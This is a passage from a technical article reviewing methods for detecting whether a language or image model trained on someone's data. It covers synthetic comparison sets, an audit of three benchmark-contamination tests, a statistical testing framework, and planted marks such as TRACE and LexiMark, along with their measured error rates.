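Those four results point to a weakness in the correction, which relies on the text classifier to find every difference between real and generated text. The classifier has only two layers. The suspect model is far larger, so its scores may identify generated text that the classifier misses, even if the model never trained on the originals. Adding these scores raised the ranking rate by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points on the four unseen sets, but by only 0.8 points on the Wikipedia texts that were in the training data.

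### Synthetic images and the share used

Łapacz and colleagues use synthetic comparison images to estimate what share of an owner's images a developer used. They note that US fair-use law considers how much of a work someone copied, which a yes-or-no test cannot establish.

An image generator makes an altered version of each of the owner's pictures. The generator has to be of a different type from the suspect model. For example, a diffusion model tends to have an unusually low loss on images from another diffusion model, so they would look like its training data. The owner's pictures then pass through the generator's image compressor, which should leave similar traces on both groups.

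The table gives the average error in percentage points for tests with 1,000 images. Each range covers four ways of estimating the share. "Real" means genuine unseen images, which an owner usually lacks.

| Suspect model | Real | Synthetic | Synthetic, with compressed originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAR-XL | 4.5–11.0 | 8.3–10.4 | 8.1–10.8 |
| RAR-XXL | 4.1–8.6 | 6.1–8.3 | 5.8–8.3 |
| VAR-24 | 8.0–17.4 | 10.3–13.2 | 11.2–12.6 |
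| VAR-30 | 3.6–9.7 | 5.9–9.7 | 9.7–10.1 |
| DiT-RF-XL (diffusion) | 6.5–9.5 | 13.0–24.9 | 21.9–27.9 |

The synthetic images worked fairly well for the first four models, which build images piece by piece, and poorly for the diffusion model. Łapacz and colleagues say that compressing the originals largely corrects the bias from synthetic images, but the average errors they report don't support this. Across the 20 combinations of model and estimator, compression reduced the error in 4, increased it in 15 and left 1 unchanged.

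Without compression, the method overestimated the share when the developer had used few of the images. Overestimates are the most worrying kind of error for an honest developer. Because no experiment had a true share of zero, an estimate of 10 per cent is not evidence that the developer used any of the images.

### An audit of three tests

Benchmarks for language models pose the same problem. If a developer trains on a benchmark's questions, high scores may reflect memorization rather than ability. Many benchmarks come with a training set and a test set, which seem to provide ready-made suspect and comparison records.

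*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tests how well three detection methods work in this setting: the 52-score method of Maini, Jia and colleagues, the synthetic method of Zhao and colleagues, and CoDeC, which needs no comparison records. CoDeC places another example from the same dataset before each text and checks whether the model's confidence falls. Examples usually help a model with unfamiliar material, so if confidence falls on more than 80 per cent of the texts, CoDeC classifies the model as probably trained on the dataset.

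The audit covered 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The table shows how many verdicts were correct where the training data was known. CoDeC scores between 60 and 80 per cent were inconclusive and did not count as correct.

| Models and data | 52-score method | Synthetic texts | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four subsets of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
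| Medical models, two benchmarks | 18 of 28 | – | 11 of 28 |
| PLLuM (Polish models), three datasets | 47 of 66 | – | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

Overall, 201 of 335 verdicts (60 per cent) were correct. Always answering "not trained" would have been correct in half of the Pythia tests.

The 52-score method did best on Pythia, where the comparison texts came from the Pile's own held-out data. It missed the Common Crawl subset on all four model sizes but made no other errors there. It did worse on OLMo 2. That model's published training data includes the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, but not the training sets of MMLU or DROP, which test general knowledge and reading. The method correctly flagged GSM8K, but it also wrongly flagged the MMLU and DROP training sets on all three model sizes.

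Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions in these benchmarks differ in difficulty, style or construction. Copies of the questions on web pages in OLMo 2's training data could also have contributed. If the questions do differ in these ways, a positive result for MMLU on any other model may reflect only those differences. An auditor could first measure the differences on models known not to have trained on the benchmark. The same check would expose false positives with image classifiers.

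Small datasets caused the opposite error, where the method missed data that a model had been trained on. It missed the MedQA-USMLE training set on all seven medical models, and it often missed PLLuM's instruction data when the test sets had only 1,150 to 1,600 examples. It also wrongly flagged some of PLLuM's alignment data, the examples used to adjust a model's behaviour late in training.

The synthetic method suffered most from lack of data. With 2,000 documents from each Pile subset, it detected none of the 16 training sets and flagged four of the 16 unseen sets. The generator had too little text to imitate, and a classifier distinguished its output from real text with a ranking rate of 79 to 90 per cent. The audit also used endings of 128 tokens, although Zhao and colleagues had limited whole sequences to 64 tokens because shorter texts are easier to imitate.

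When Zarzecki and colleagues switched to texts released by the method's developers, which came from a generator trained on nearly the full subsets, the ranking rate fell to between 51 and 57 per cent. The method made no false accusations and detected seven of the 16 training sets, for 23 correct verdicts out of 32. It still failed to detect Common Crawl and Stack Exchange on every model, so more data solved only part of the problem. Most benchmarks are too small to provide that much text. The method's good score on OLMo 2 is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "not trained" would have given 12 correct verdicts out of 15.

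CoDeC gave nearly the same score to the training and test sets of the same dataset. It flagged all 32 Pythia sets, including 16 unseen ones. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend it only for comparing many models on one dataset to find outliers.

They also tested models whose makers have not fully disclosed their training data. On GSM8K, the 52-score method flagged the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families but not Gemma 3, and they infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on GSM8K. Gemma's lower CoDeC scores also support this, but the 52-score method missed so many known training sets elsewhere that its failure to flag Gemma 3 adds little evidence. They conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace a developer's records of its training data.

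### Error guarantees and their price

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, specify what an auditor must assume to control false positives. Their null hypothesis is that scores for the documents in a collection have the same distribution as scores for similar documents that the developer confirmed it did not use.

Each document's score combines evidence from its passages, or chunks. A logistic regression turns several membership scores into one number per chunk, and comparing that number with those of unseen chunks gives a p-value for each chunk. The score of a document with *J* chunks is

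*T* = (1/*J*) × [cot(π*p*₁) + cot(π*p*₂) + … + cot(π*p*_J)]

The cotangent is zero at *p* = 0.5 and very large when *p* is close to zero, so one strongly memorised passage can make *T* large. If seven of eight chunks have p-values of 0.5 and the eighth has 0.001, *T* is about 40. For independent chunks, that would correspond to a p-value of 0.008 for the whole document.

To test the collection, the auditor rescales the document scores to lie between 0 and 1 and computes the energy distance between the two groups:

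2E|*U* − *V*| − E|*U* − *U*′| − E|*V* − *V*′|

Here *U* and *U*′ are scores of two random documents from the owner's collection, and *V* and *V*′ are scores of two random unseen documents. The distance is zero only if the two groups' scores have identical distributions. The auditor then reshuffles the documents between the groups many times and counts how often the new distance is at least as large as the original. If the scores are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, the test flags at most a share α of the collections for which that hypothesis is true, even if the scores depend on one another.

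In tests with Pythia-6.9B, half of the arXiv papers in each collection were training data. The test flagged about 75 per cent of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. A separate procedure identifies individual training documents while keeping the expected share of false accusations below 10 per cent. It found fewer than a tenth of the training papers in those collections, so an owner may be able to show that a developer used some of its papers without being able to say which ones.

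The framework needs fair comparison texts but does not find them. Two of its steps require documents confirmed to be unseen, and fitting the regression requires labelled examples of both used and unused documents. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might supply the labels, but a developer accused of copying may not do so.

They also prove a bound for unfair comparisons. If the real joint distribution of scores differs from an exchangeable one by at most δ, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than δ, the false positive rate can rise from α to at most α + δ. In the columnist's example, a test on 100 columns of each kind with α = 0.05 would flag the honest model about 88 per cent of the time. This implies a δ of at least 0.83, which makes the guarantee almost useless. In practice, an auditor cannot measure δ directly, because that would require knowing how the disputed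 texts would score if the developer had not used them.

Their own experiments show the difficulty. One uses BookTection, which treats 105 books from 2021 or earlier as probable training data and 60 books from 2023 as unseen. Das and colleagues had already said they expected BookTection to have the same flaws as BookMIA. Another experiment uses medical questions and answers. When a tenth of the tested records were training data, adding more long answers to the comparison set raised the share of false accusations above the promised 10 per cent.

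### Marks planted before publication

Before publishing a dataset, an owner can make the comparison fair by adding a randomly chosen mark, such as a nine-digit number, and keeping the unused marks as comparison records. If the owner's choice did not influence the model, a mark drawn from 1,000 possibilities has at most a 1 per cent chance of being among the ten that the model predicts best, so the published mark can be evidence of training without ranking first. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend meaningless strings, which nobody is likely to quote or discuss.

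TRACE, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Leave No Trace*, spreads the mark through the whole text. A language model rewrites the dataset before release. A secret key gives every possible next token a set of scores, each 0 or 1, that depend on the preceding words, and the rewriting slightly favours tokens with high scores. A model fine-tuned on the result picks up some of this preference. The owner later asks the suspect model questions from the dataset and scores its answers with the key. Under the null hypothesis, the expected score is ½, so the owner needs no comparison texts and no access to probabilities. The test statistic is

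*Z* = (average score − ½) × √(4*dn*)

where *n* is the number of tokens scored and *d* is the effective number of scores per token. With 40,000 tokens and one score each, an average of 0.51 would give a *Z* of 4 and a p-value of about 0.00003. TRACE scores only the tokens where another language model finds many continuations plausible, because the rewriting had the most freedom there.

In tests on four datasets and three models, 10 of the 12 p-values were below 10⁻⁸, and the other two were 0.03 and 0.05. After further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples, the p-value for one model rose from 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶. The marked data had appeared two or three times late in training, so the results may not hold for a text that a developer mixes into trillions of tokens.

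TRACE flagged none of the 12 models that had not trained on the marked data, but their p-values suggest an error in the formula. Five of the 12 rounded to 1.00, and a correct formula would give a value that high only about once in 200 tests. The scores probably vary more than the formula assumes, perhaps because a repeated phrase gets the same score each time. Here the error favoured the developer, but with another key it could favour the owner. Drawing many unused keys at random and ranking the real key's score among theirs would restore the guarantee, provided the prompts contain no marked text, because a model could copy the mark from the prompt. TRACE does use marked text as prompts for datasets without questions, and the false-positive checks did not cover those datasets.

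LexiMark, from German, Antebi and colleagues (2025), replaces the five least common words in each sentence with even rarer synonyms, which a model is more likely to memorise. In one experiment, six marked records and six comparison records were enough for an average p-value below 0.05, compared with 40 of each without the marks. This strengthens the signal but doesn't make the comparison fairer, because the choice of synonyms isn't random and the comparison records still have to be similar marked texts that the model has not seen. An owner could fix this by writing two versions of each text with different synonyms, tossing a coin to decide which one to publish, and keeping the other for comparison.

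A copier can also remove the marks. Replacing the rarest words with common synonyms reduced detection of LexiMark to about the level for unmarked text, but made the copier's model worse at predicting text.

None of these marks would help the columnist with the columns from 2015 to 2021. Marking them now would only reveal whether a developer trained on the marked versions, and any developer could still train on an old, unmarked copy.
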